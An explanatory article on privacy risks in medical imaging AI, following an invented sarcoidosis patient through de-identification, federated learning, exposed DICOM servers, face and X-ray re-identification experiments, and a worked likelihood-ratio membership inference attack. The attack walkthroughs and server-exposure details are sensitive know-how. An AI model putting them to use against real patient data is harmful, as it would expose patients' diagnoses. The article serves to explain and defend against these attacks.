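# Secure, privacy-preserving and federated machine learning in medical imaging

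## How scans train AI, what can leak, and which protections are proposed

Medical imaging AI models analyse scans, such as chest X-rays and CTs, for tasks such as identifying probable tumours, outlining organs and predicting the course of a disease. Developers train these models on large numbers of past patient scans. Privacy-preserving machine learning aims to produce a useful model from such data without revealing anything about individual patients. "Secure" machine learning usually means protecting the model itself from theft and tampering. Federated learning, the best-known technique in the area, trains one model across several hospitals without the scans leaving the hospitals.

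Hospitals look for partners because a single hospital seldom has enough cases. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) give the example of cancer in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. The United States had more than two million new cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them. Copying every hospital's scans to one place would address this shortage, but it requires many legal agreements and creates a single point of failure for security.

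Ruth Keller, an invented patient, goes to an emergency department with a cough, has a chest X-ray, and is diagnosed with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Her hospital later helps train a model that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient's sarcoidosis will worsen within two years. Everyone in the training set has the disease, so anyone who learns that a patient's scan was included also learns the patient's diagnosis.

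### From the scanner to the archive

The X-ray machine writes a file in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the format that hospitals worldwide use for scans. According to DICOM's *Media Storage and File Format for Media Interchange* (2024), the file opens with 128 bytes that software may use or leave blank, followed by the four letters "DICM", some technical entries about the file, and the data set. The data set holds the pixels along with other entries, each labelled with a numerical tag. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2022) assigns (0010,0010) to the patient's full name and (0010,0020) to the patient's ID. Strictly, the header is only the part before the data set, but most people in the field use the word for every entry other than the pixels, including the one that holds Mrs Keller's name.

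The file travels from the machine to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's central store for images. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a PACS is hard to defend because it must exchange data with scanners, patient registries and other clinical systems. Some hospitals run several archives, some keep images in cloud storage, and outside specialists log in remotely. An intruder can enter through any of these connections and move from the archive to the rest of the network.

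The threat here is file theft. A thief who copies Mrs Keller's file needs no knowledge of machine learning, because the file contains her name, the date and the picture. The remedies are ordinary hospital IT measures, such as access control, encrypted storage and network separation.

### From the archive to the training set

Before Mrs Keller's X-ray enters a training set, the hospital de-identifies it by removing or replacing her name and other direct identifiers. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) details how this was done for the release of 377,110 images of 65,379 patients from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Under that scheme, a random eight-digit number would replace her hospital number, and all her dates would move by the same interval, to around the 2100s. Researchers could still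 tell that her second X-ray came three weeks after her first, but not in which season or on which day of the week either was taken.

The pixels needed separate treatment because X-ray machines often "burn in" text, writing it onto the picture itself. Most of this text is harmless, such as which side is left or how the patient stood, but some of it gives a name or date of birth. Johnson and colleagues ran text-recognition software over every image and blacked out whatever looked like an identifier. They then had two reviewers check each of 6,900 images by eye and found no identifying text left. In a sample of 2,238 written reports, software missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, none of them a patient's name. If the sample was typical, the full set of 227,835 reports would have held around 800 such words, mostly doctors' names and initials. That is a good result, and it came from careful work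 by a specialist team. Even so, the team did not rely on cleaning alone. Anyone who wants the data must take a course, go through a credentialing process and sign an agreement not to attempt re-identification.

DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) lists which header entries to delete, blank or replace, but warns that following the list does not guarantee the removal of all identifying information. Manufacturers add private entries that no standard list can fully cover. Someone who already has the original image could also match its pixels to the de-identified copy, though the standard accepts that a hospital may reasonably judge this risk negligible. Deleting the whole header would remove technical settings that developers need. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that identifying details may sit in hundreds of different tags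 alongside these settings, which matter because a model trained on one scanner configuration may fail on images from another.

At this stage, an attacker could re-identify the de-identified scan as Ruth Keller's by matching it with outside data that carries her name, such as another copy of the image. The risk depends on the body part. A head CT, unlike a chest X-ray, contains the shape of the face.

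### From the training set to the model

A model of this kind is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the formula gives good answers. Even the small network for reading handwritten digits that McMahan, Moore and colleagues used in their first tests of federated learning had 1,663,370 weights (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016).

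It goes in small steps. The software takes a batch of X-rays, Mrs Keller's among them, and computes a prediction for each. It compares the predictions with what happened to the patients and sums up the error in one number, the loss. Then it works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that says how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Moving every weight a little in the opposite direction reduces the error:

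w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w is the weights, b is the batch, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If η is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient entry of 1.0 moves to 0.40. The software repeats this for each batch, usually going through the whole training set many times.

After training, the developers can put the scans away and install only the weights in hospital software, which takes a new X-ray and returns a probability. The model contains no image files, but its weights were calculated partly from Mrs Keller's X-ray, which was used in every pass. They may therefore retain details peculiar to her as well as the general look of worsening sarcoidosis. This is called memorisation, a property of the model that attacks can exploit. Developers cannot simply train it away, because some memorisation of training labels is necessary for nearly the best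 possible accuracy on new cases, according to a result by Feldman cited in NIST's (2025) catalogue of attacks on machine learning. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026), a review of 87 studies, reports that patients with rare diseases are most at risk because models tend to memorise unusual profiles when there are few others like them.

### What each attacker starts with and what each one learns

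Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, change and already know. An attacker with "black-box" access can only send scans to the deployed model and read its answers, while one with "white-box" access has the model's weights. In Mrs Keller's case, the main threats compare as follows.

| Threat | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gains |
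|---|---|---|
| Theft of files | A way into the hospital's network or archive | Her name, her scan and everything else in the file |
| Re-identification | Her de-identified scan and an outside record with her name on it | The fact that the scan is hers, and whatever the training set records with it |
| Membership inference | Her scan, and access to the model's answers or weights | A yes or no: she was in the training set, or she was not |
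| Reconstruction | The model, or an update sent during training, but not her scan | Her scan or a close likeness, with no name attached |
| Model theft | Access to the weights, or the right to send many queries | The model or a working imitation of it |

Membership inference tests whether an image the attacker already has was in the training set, whereas reconstruction recovers images the attacker doesn't have. Suppose an insurer holds a patient's X-ray from a routine check-up. If the model's behaviour reveals that this X-ray was in a training set made up only of sarcoidosis patients, the insurer learns that the patient has sarcoidosis. If the training set had instead consisted of everyone who came through the emergency department, the insurer would learn little more than that the patient had visited the hospital. The harm therefore depends on how the developers chose their patients as well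 as on the model.

In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover an X-ray they do not have. However, an image produced by a model may not show a real patient. NIST distinguishes the recovery of actual training examples from "model inversion", which produces a typical member of a class. An image of average sarcoid lungs reveals nothing about Mrs Keller. Even a faithful copy of her own X-ray would have no name attached, so the attacker would still have to re-identify it.

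Model theft mainly harms whoever paid for the model. NIST also counts it as a privacy violation because it reveals confidential information about the model. It can put patients' data at risk too, since an attacker with the model's weights can mount stronger attacks than one who can only send queries. Another attack NIST lists is property inference, which recovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain characteristic. It doesn't identify individuals, but it may embarrass a hospital or expose a community. Adversarial examples, which are scans altered to make the model give a wrong diagnosis, are a separate problem because they don't reveal data.

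### Federated averaging with three hospitals

McMahan and colleagues at Google designed federated learning for phones, where the sensitive data were photographs and typed messages. Hospitals can use their algorithm, federated averaging, with little change. A coordinator, which may be one of the hospitals or an outside body, runs it in rounds.

1. The coordinator sends the current weights to the hospitals. (With phones it picks a random fraction of them each round; three hospitals would normally all take part.)
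2. Each hospital divides its own scans into batches and applies the training step to one batch after another, for one or more passes through its data.
3. Each hospital sends back its changed weights. This is its update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of scans, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

For K hospitals, where hospital k has nₖ scans out of a total of n and returns weights wₖ, the new shared weights are

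w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

Suppose three hospitals have 10,000 scans between them, and one model weight is 0.50 when the round begins. Mrs Keller's X-ray is at hospital C, the smallest.

| Hospital | Scans | Share (nₖ/n) | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to 0.51, the new value of the weight. Weighting each hospital by its number of scans gives every scan equal influence on the result. A plain average of the three hospitals would have given about 0.63, and hospital C's thousand scans would have counted as much as hospital A's six thousand.

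A simple case shows why averaging can work. Suppose each hospital takes only one step, on all its scans at once, with η at 0.1. The weights in the table then correspond to gradient entries of 1.0, −1.0 and −4.0. Their weighted average is −0.1, and a single step with that gradient moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.51. Averaging the hospitals' models therefore gives the same result as one step on all their scans together, without pooling them.

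In practice, each site takes many training steps before reporting back because communication is slow, so the exact match no longer holds. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that averaging two separately trained networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one, and they showed this problem in two digit-recognition networks that started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights, the averaged network did better on the full data than either original. Federated averaging starts all sites from the same weights in each round, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than training with one step per round. However, hospitals differ in their patients and imaging protocols, and Ay and colleagues report that plain federated averaging loses accuracy on such uneven data.

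### Who holds the data, and what can still leak

In federated learning, Mrs Keller's X-ray stays in hospital C's archive, under hospital C's rules, and no partner receives a copy. But there is a strong argument that federation alone does not rule out others learning something about her.

The three hospitals' archives are as open to theft as they were before, although the project doesn't create a fourth archive containing all the scans. Hospital C also sends out an update computed partly from the patient's scan. The coordinator can read this update, which is based on 1,000 patients at one hospital, and so can an eavesdropper if the hospital sends it unencrypted. All three hospitals receive the shared model every round, and its users receive it at the end, along with anything it has memorised. Because each hospital holds a full set of weights, a thief could steal the model from any of them.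 A dishonest partner can also send a doctored update that spoils the model for the others.

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their method still requires some trust in the coordinator and that its privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. An update can never carry more information than the data behind it and will generally carry much less, but that may still be enough to expose private details. They gave the example of a simple text model with one weight per word, where the non-zero entries in a phone's gradient reveal exactly which words its owner has typed. They expected the summed gradients of an image network to be harder to interpret, but said attacks were still possible.

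Ellrott and colleagues call federated learning "not a privacy panacea" and say that it shifts risk and accountability without eliminating them. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, observes that it offers no formal guarantee and that many of the assurances associated with it come from added safeguards. The point about guarantees is hard to dispute, since nothing in the averaging formula limits what an update may reveal. Only experiments can show how much updates and models reveal in realistic conditions. Federated learning still has a real benefit, because no outside body has to receive, store and guard a copy of everyone's scans.

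### Protections that cover the gaps

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the result. In the usual version, the training software caps each scan's contribution to the gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that the finished weights are much the same with or without any one scan. The privacy budget, ε, sets how similar the weights must be, and smaller values mean stronger protection. DP is applied during training but still protects the deployed model, because no later processing of the noisy result can undo the limit. It therefore restricts both membership inference and reconstruction. It does not change the archived scans and, as NIST notes, gives no guarantee against model theft. If the coordinator adds the noise, it still sees the raw updates. Noise can also reduce accuracy, and Ay and colleagues warn that small patient groups may bear most of the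 loss.

Secure aggregation keeps a curious coordinator from seeing individual hospitals' updates. The hospitals mask their updates so that the masks cancel when the coordinator adds them up. In the example above, the coordinator would obtain 0.51 without seeing the 0.09 from hospital C. This protects only the updates during training. The coordinator and every later user can read the averaged model as easily as before. Secure aggregation also protects small federations less than large ones. If hospitals A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract them from the total to recover hospital C's. A coordinator who cannot see individual updates will also find it harder to detect one that has been tampered with.

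With secure multi-party computation, the hospitals can go further and hide the whole calculation. They split each secret number into random-looking shares. Hospital C might split a pixel value of 137 into 412 and −275 and send the two shares to different computers, neither of which can recover the value from its share alone. The computers calculate on the shares and combine only the final result. This protects the data during the calculation, provided the parties holding the shares do not collude. Ay and colleagues stress that the finished model is still as exposed to membership inference as any other.

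Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting them, and is best suited to models already in use. Mrs Keller's doctor could encrypt a new X-ray and send it to a company's server, which would compute a prediction without being able to read the X-ray or the result, because only the doctor has the key. Training a whole network under encryption is still largely impractical, according to Ay and colleagues, although hospitals can encrypt just their model updates and let the coordinator add them together in encrypted form. Even when encryption hides the new scan from the company, a customer could still use the decrypted predictions to probe the model for information about the patients whose scans trained it.

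A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. The hospital can check which program is inside before sending anything. Training, diagnosis and the coordinator's averaging can all take place there, but the hospital has to trust the chip and its maker. The weaknesses Ay and colleagues list include failures of the program check and side channels, which are clues such as timing that can be observed from outside. When a model leaves the protected area, it still contains any details it memorised.

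Of these five, only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals. The other four control who can observe the computation, so designers combine the techniques. In a common arrangement, each hospital in a federation adds noise to its update, and secure aggregation then lets the coordinator see only the noisy sum. Jacquemin cites reviewers who think federated learning may be private enough for medical research only with both differential privacy and secure multi-party computation. Ay and colleagues found no standard way to assess how well combined techniques protect privacy, and the assumptions behind one technique may not hold once another is added.

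## Recorded hospital leaks and experiments that put names back on scans

Most medical-image leaks on public record happened because hospitals and clinics left imaging servers open to the internet or because intruders broke into companies that stored patient files, not because anyone attacked an AI model. Researchers have also shown in experiments that software can match a de-identified scan to a photograph or to another scan of the same person. The leaks make these experiments more worrying because identifying someone this way requires a named image to match against, and leaked images often include names.

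### Open servers and stolen archives

DICOM is a network protocol as well as a file format. A computer connected to a DICOM server can send commands to check that the server is responding (C-ECHO), search for patients (C-FIND), and download their files (C-GET). The standard does not require servers to check who is connecting, and many products ship with authentication turned off.

In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned every address in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, for exposed medical imaging servers, checking five ports that DICOM software commonly uses. They report in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that they went no further than C-ECHO, DICOM's connection test, so they saw no patient records. Removing honeypots, which are decoys that attract intruders, and other machines that only resemble imaging servers cut the apparent number by 39%, to 3,979. All of these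 accepted unauthenticated connections and lacked encryption, and 1,551 had known, remotely exploitable flaws. About half showed no sign of maintenance over the next five months, and warning the owners led to only modest, short-lived improvement.

Other surveys reached similar totals. Huq and Alves used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 3,627 servers, a third of them in the United States. Their report, *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, came from a security company that sells protection for these systems. Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, also counted the exposed records, as the security firm Greenbone had in 2019. According to SecurityWeek, Greenbone found 737 million images on 590 systems, and 400 million of the images were easy to download. When Greenbone looked again that November, more archives had gone offline than had appeared,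 but the number of exposed images had risen to 1.19 billion.

| Survey | Date | Open servers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbone, reported by SecurityWeek | 2019 | 590 | 24.5 million patient records |
| Yazdanmehr | 2023 | 3,806 | 16.1 million personal and 43.5 million health records |
| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | 3,627 | Not examined |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 | Not examined |

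The surveys scanned and filtered differently, so the table does not show a sevenfold rise since 2019. The last three agree fairly well, so the number of servers is probably several thousand. It is less clear how much patient data they hold today, because counting records means querying other people's medical archives, which Yaben and colleagues refused to do on ethical grounds.

An open server also doesn't prove that files were stolen. Yaben and colleagues ran decoy servers for 324 days and found that most visitors who sent a C-ECHO never tried to take any files. They suggest that skilled intruders may have recognised the decoys and left, but a survey like theirs, which also stops at C-ECHO, would look the same in the logs.

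US hospitals, insurers and their contractors must report any breach affecting 500 or more people to the Department of Health and Human Services, which publishes a list. The largest breach of 2026, as of August, exposed 15 million people's data held by a dental and vision benefits administrator, according to Hughes (2026), in *DentaQuest breach exposes data of 15M people, a record this year*. These totals do not show how many people had scans exposed.

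Two other recent cases are closer to imaging. Intruders had access to the cloud storage of Aesto, a company that archives old records for medical facilities, for about two weeks in December 2025. Greig (2026), in *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked from Aesto*, reports that they took names, Social Security numbers and medical information. The breach affected at least 30 healthcare organisations, and Aesto did not tell regulators how many people were involved until September 2026. Thompson (2026), in *Lumexa data breach exposes medical records of Butte residents*, covers a breach at an imaging company, which was under federal investigation in July 2026.

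### Why no attack through a model is on record

One of these incidents came from AI research, though none involved an attack on a trained model. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that people at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York put radiology patients' information into AI tools without permission. The information included record numbers, dates and diagnoses, but no names. The institution found no evidence that outsiders had seen it.

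Nobody appears to have publicly documented a real attack on patients through a trained imaging model. *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is based on a research study. The entry describes the harm as "realized", but AI generated that classification.

The lack of reported attacks of this kind is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals cannot report attacks they do not notice. An investigator could later establish that the Aesto intruders had entered a computer system and taken files. But testing whether Mrs Keller was in a training set might look like any customer's query, and someone who had the model's weights could do it on a private computer, where the hospital keeps no logs. If an insurer then turned her down, she would have no way to connect the refusal with the model.

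Another, more reassuring explanation is that criminals have little reason to attack models while they may be able to get names and scans directly from thousands of servers. The record would look much the same under either explanation, but experiments can at least establish what an attacker could do.

### Faces rebuilt from head scans

The best-known matching experiment is by Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*. They photographed 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had recently had head MRIs for research at the Mayo Clinic. An automated system rebuilt each face from the MRI and produced ten photograph-like pictures of it. Microsoft's commercial face-recognition software then compared the real photographs with the 84 rebuilt faces. It ranked the correct scan first for 70 people (83%), compared with about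 1% expected by chance, and in the top five for 80 (95%).

Later tests with MRI and Microsoft's software reached match rates of 97% or 98%. Microsoft has since restricted access to its face-recognition service, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, tried free software on 182 people. The best version matched 59% of them. For other types of scan, *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* cites match rates of up to 83% for CT and 42% for PET, which tracks a radioactive tracer in the body.

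### Defacing and attempts to undo it

Defacing software alters the face in a head scan before release. Some tools cut the face away or blur it. Another, mri_reface, replaces it with an average face fitted to the patient's head, blends the edges and leaves the brain unchanged. Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, tested both tools on scans of 207 people. Microsoft's software matched 98.1% of the original scans, but only 8.2% of those altered with mri_reface and 11.6% of those altered with MiDeFace.

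Defacing scans seems to do little harm to brain research. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* compared four tools on 183 scans from a large Alzheimer's study and found only minor effects on standard measurements. Some tools altered brain tissue in a few scans, and the study's leaders chose mri_reface mainly because it altered none. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) points out that defacing large collections also takes considerable computing power and money. The results for brain measurements may not apply to a model that outlines tumours in the jaw or sinuses, because it may need some of the anatomy that defacing removes.

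Software can generate a plausible face for a defaced scan, but it may not be the right one, so match rates are a better test of whether an attacker can recover the real face. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) summarises a 2021 follow-up by Schwarz's team with 157 people. Three common defacing tools reduced the match rate from 97% to between 3% and 10%. When the team added an average face to the defaced scans, the rate rose to between 28% and 38%. Defacing had left parts of the real face in some scans, and the added face probably gave the recognition software enough structure to use the remaining individual detail.

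### From 157 candidates to a city

In the Mayo experiments, every person photographed also had a scan in the pool, so these percentages are not the chance that a stranger could name a given scan. A real attacker often would not know whether someone's scan was in the pool, and software that always picks the closest face will pick one even for a person who was never scanned.

*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* distinguishes between looking for a known person in a small set of scans, which Schwarz and colleagues tested, and searching the whole population for the person in an unidentified scan, which is much harder.

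Jwa and colleagues estimated how much harder it is to match scans to photographs when the pool of people is larger. No collection of paired photographs and scans is big enough to test this directly, so they simulated one. They gave each simulated person 1,000 random features, added noise to make a second copy, and had a program match each copy to the closest original. They set the noise so that the program did about as well with 157 people as the face-recognition software had done on defaced scans. Then they enlarged the pool, using census figures for the Pittsburgh area.

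| Pool | Who is in it | Defaced scans matched | Matched after an average face is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | The original volunteers | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | Black women aged 25–29 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | Women aged 25–29 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 423,000 | Women aged 20–49 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 865,000 | Adults aged 20–49 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

This is a good reason not to read "38% matched" as "38% identifiable". It fits the view in *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* that there was no evidence of anyone picking an individual out of a large population from a properly defaced scan. The attacker in the simulation also has a usable photograph of everyone in the pool, which is a generous advantage.

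The simulation is limited because it uses random numbers instead of real faces, and its whole curve depends on results from one group of 157 people. More importantly, Jwa and colleagues did not simulate scans with the face intact, so their low figures do not apply to head scans that a hospital releases without defacing. The pool can also be much smaller than a city. For example, a colleague who knows that someone joined a study of 200 people has only 200 scans to search.

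### Matching one chest X-ray or brain to another

A neural network can often be used to tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, even though they show the shape of the ribs and lungs and not the face. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, keeping some patients out of training for the test. The network recognised 46,434 of 50,000 pairs from the same patient and wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 pairs from different patients. Its AUC was 0.994, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

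An error rate of 1.8% would be a serious problem in a search. Comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 images would produce about 2,000 false matches, while the average patient has only three or four images in the collection. An attacker could require a higher score before accepting a match, but would then miss more real ones.

Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In a test set of 25,596 images, the closest match to an X-ray came from the same patient 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 94% on 6,454 images from a Stanford collection and 88% on 781 images from a COVID-19 collection, neither of which the network had trained on. The smallest set gave the worst result, so differences between image collections can matter more than the number of images searched. Almost every X-ray in the main test had another image from the same patient in the set, so the 99.6% figure does not measure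 how the method performs when the patient is absent.

One version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later image made almost no difference. Packhäuser and colleagues suspected that marks left by the hospital's anonymisation might have helped the network, and partly for that reason they tested it on outside collections.

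People can also be identified from the brain itself. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which software re-identified 66% to 73% of subjects after defacing by comparing features of the brain. The paper's own experiment tested embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained model computes from a scan, which a hospital might share in place of images. With the most revealing of five models, the embedding closest to a given scan's embedding belonged to the same person up to 99% of the time in a group of 69 people, and over 90% of the time in a group of 150.

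Those are small pools, and the group of 69 had between seven and eight scans per person on average, so a search usually had several correct answers. The results show that converting a scan into numbers is not enough to make it anonymous, but they don't show that anyone could find a patient among a million others.

### When an attacker has a second, named image

Matching two chest X-rays reveals a name only if one of them already has a name attached. This is the main reply from researchers who want to keep sharing data. *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* accepts that the folds of the brain could probably identify a person, but notes that an attacker would first need another image of the same brain.

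In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) asked brain-imaging specialists to rate 34 types of data. They classed only one type, unaltered MRI or CT of the head, as identifiable. They classed 20 as "distinctive", meaning the data can single a person out but pose no obvious risk of revealing a name, and 13 as low likelihood. They reason that there are very few public collections of named brain scans to compare against. They also complain that many papers say "identification" when they have only shown that one scan can be matched to another.

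The complaint is fair, and the argument holds for a stranger who has downloaded a research dataset and has nothing else to compare it with. It doesn't hold for an intact head scan, because named photographs of faces are common online. It is also much weaker against someone who already holds medical images, such as another hospital or an insurer. Pernet and colleagues answer that hospital records are access-controlled and closely monitored. Many are, but the records on the 3,979 open servers were not. Packhäuser and colleagues list breaches, accidental releases and stolen CDs as ways an attacker could get a named X-ray.

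Suppose Mrs Keller had a routine chest X-ray years before her diagnosis, and her clinic's server was open to the internet. A thief who copied the file would have her name and an image of healthy lungs. If the sarcoidosis training set were public, matching the stolen X-ray to her image in that set would reveal her disease. If the stolen file already recorded the diagnosis, the match would add little. The danger is greatest when the leaked image is old or uninformative and the research set is detailed.

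The consensus is also limited for hospital AI because the experts rated brains and skulls without visible abnormalities, whereas hospitals often train models on patients who have them. Pernet and colleagues warn that an unusual bone structure can identify someone even after defacing. The ratings are also informed opinion rather than measurement, and four to seven specialists decided them for each group of data types.

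### What header cleaning misses

Removing names from the header doesn't reduce image quality unless someone also has to black out text on the image. But removal can fail in large datasets. In 2017, Google and the US National Institutes of Health planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays, and cancelled two days before release because some of the images still contained personal information, according to Packhäuser and colleagues.

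Even correctly cleaned scans usually come with the patient's age and sex, in the header or an accompanying spreadsheet. In the Pittsburgh simulation, filtering by sex, race and a narrower age band cut the pool from 865,000 people to 6,500 and raised the match rate for defaced scans with an added face from 0.6% to 8.6%. Deleting these details would make matching harder, but developers need them to check whether a model works equally well for women and men, or for old and young patients. Pernet and colleagues suggest replacing exact values with ranges, which keeps some of the information while making fewer patients unique.

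## Experiments that test whether a patient was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a patient's data was used to train a model. An attacker needs only a scan of the patient and access to the finished model, whereas matching a stolen X-ray against a research collection requires a copy of the collection. In experiments on medical models, membership inference works almost perfectly on some patients and hardly at all on most others. Researchers disagree about whether that is a serious threat.

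### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Models are often slightly more confident about scans they were trained on than about new ones. The simplest attack labels a scan as training data if the model classifies it correctly with high confidence. This produces many mistakes, because a model can be just as confident about an easy scan it was not trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the likelihood-ratio attack, which estimates how confident a model would be about a given scan with and without training on it.

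Suppose an insurer has the X-ray from Mrs Keller's emergency visit, but not the diagnosis that followed, and can query the sarcoidosis model. The attack has four steps.

1. The insurer gathers similar X-rays and trains many models of its own, as much like the hospital's as it can manage. These are called reference models or shadow models. Half of them train on Mrs Keller's X-ray and half do not.
2. It asks each reference model about her X-ray and notes the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
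3. It fits one bell curve to the models that trained on her X-ray and another to the models that did not.
4. It sends her X-ray to the hospital's model, converts the answer in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A large ratio suggests that the hospital trained on her X-ray.

Say the converted values average 2.0 (a probability of 88%) for models that trained on her X-ray and 1.0 (73%) for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the hospital's model gives a probability of 90%, the converted value is 2.2, where the curve for models that trained on her X-ray is about 16 times as high as the curve for the others. The insurer then has to choose a cut-off for this ratio. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more patients who were in the training data.

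The attack also assumes that the insurer knows the correct answer, in this case whether Mrs Keller's disease got worse. An insurer that doesn't know she is ill can't know this. It could try both possible answers, but this would cause more false alarms.

Training new models for every target takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues also tested a version that uses only models trained without the target. This version checks whether the real model is unusually confident about the target compared with those models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

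The two bell curves also give a score for how exposed a single record is:

AUC = Φ((μᵢₙ − μₒᵤₜ) / √(σᵢₙ² + σₒᵤₜ²))

Here μᵢₙ and σᵢₙ are the mean and standard deviation for models that trained on the record, μₒᵤₜ and σₒᵤₜ are those for models that did not, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For Mrs Keller, the difference in means is 1.0 and the square root is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. Dividing gives 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is about 0.92. So if one model of each kind were picked at random, the model that had trained on her X-ray would be more confident about 92% of the time. If the two curves coincided, the score would be 0.5.

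These curves give an AUC of 0.92, but an attacker who tolerates only one false alarm in 1,000 would detect the patient in only about 14% of the models trained on her X-ray. An AUC of 0.95 would raise this to about 22%, if both curves are equally wide.

### Seven medical datasets, scored patient by patient

Until recently, researchers mostly reported an attack's average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues showed why this is misleading by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One is always right for a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful, because its results for a few people are reliable.

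On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a simple attack based on the model's error was right about 60% of the time when guessing whether an image was in the training data. Among the 1% of images it ranked as the most likely members of the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, their attack found 8.4% of the members, while the simple attack found practically none.

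Knolle, Menten and colleagues gave every patient a separate score in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study of seven datasets published in *Nature* in June 2026.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
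| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | Images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | 28,542 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a growth |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models were trained on any given patient's data and about 100 were not, enough to draw both bell curves for every record. Each model's training set included either all of a patient's records or none, because splitting the data by record in early trials had underestimated the risk to patients with several similar images. Each patient's final score was the highest AUC among their records, since confirming that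 one record was in the training data is enough to confirm that the patient was.

In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, and the attack scored almost perfectly on some of them, even though its overall results were close to guessing. Measuring overall success at a very low false-positive rate did not reveal these patients' vulnerability either. The models were not badly trained. The team used standard measures against overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones, and the models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

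Taking each patient's highest score somewhat overstates the attack's success. The women in the mammography dataset had an average of between 18 and 19 images each, and an attacker who has one of a woman's images may not have the most revealing one. A patient with many images also has more chances of getting a high score by luck. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested how much luck could raise scores in a similar experiment with about three images per patient. They assigned membership at random, so there was nothing to detect, and 99% of patients scored below about 0.61, so luck can't explain a score of 0.95.

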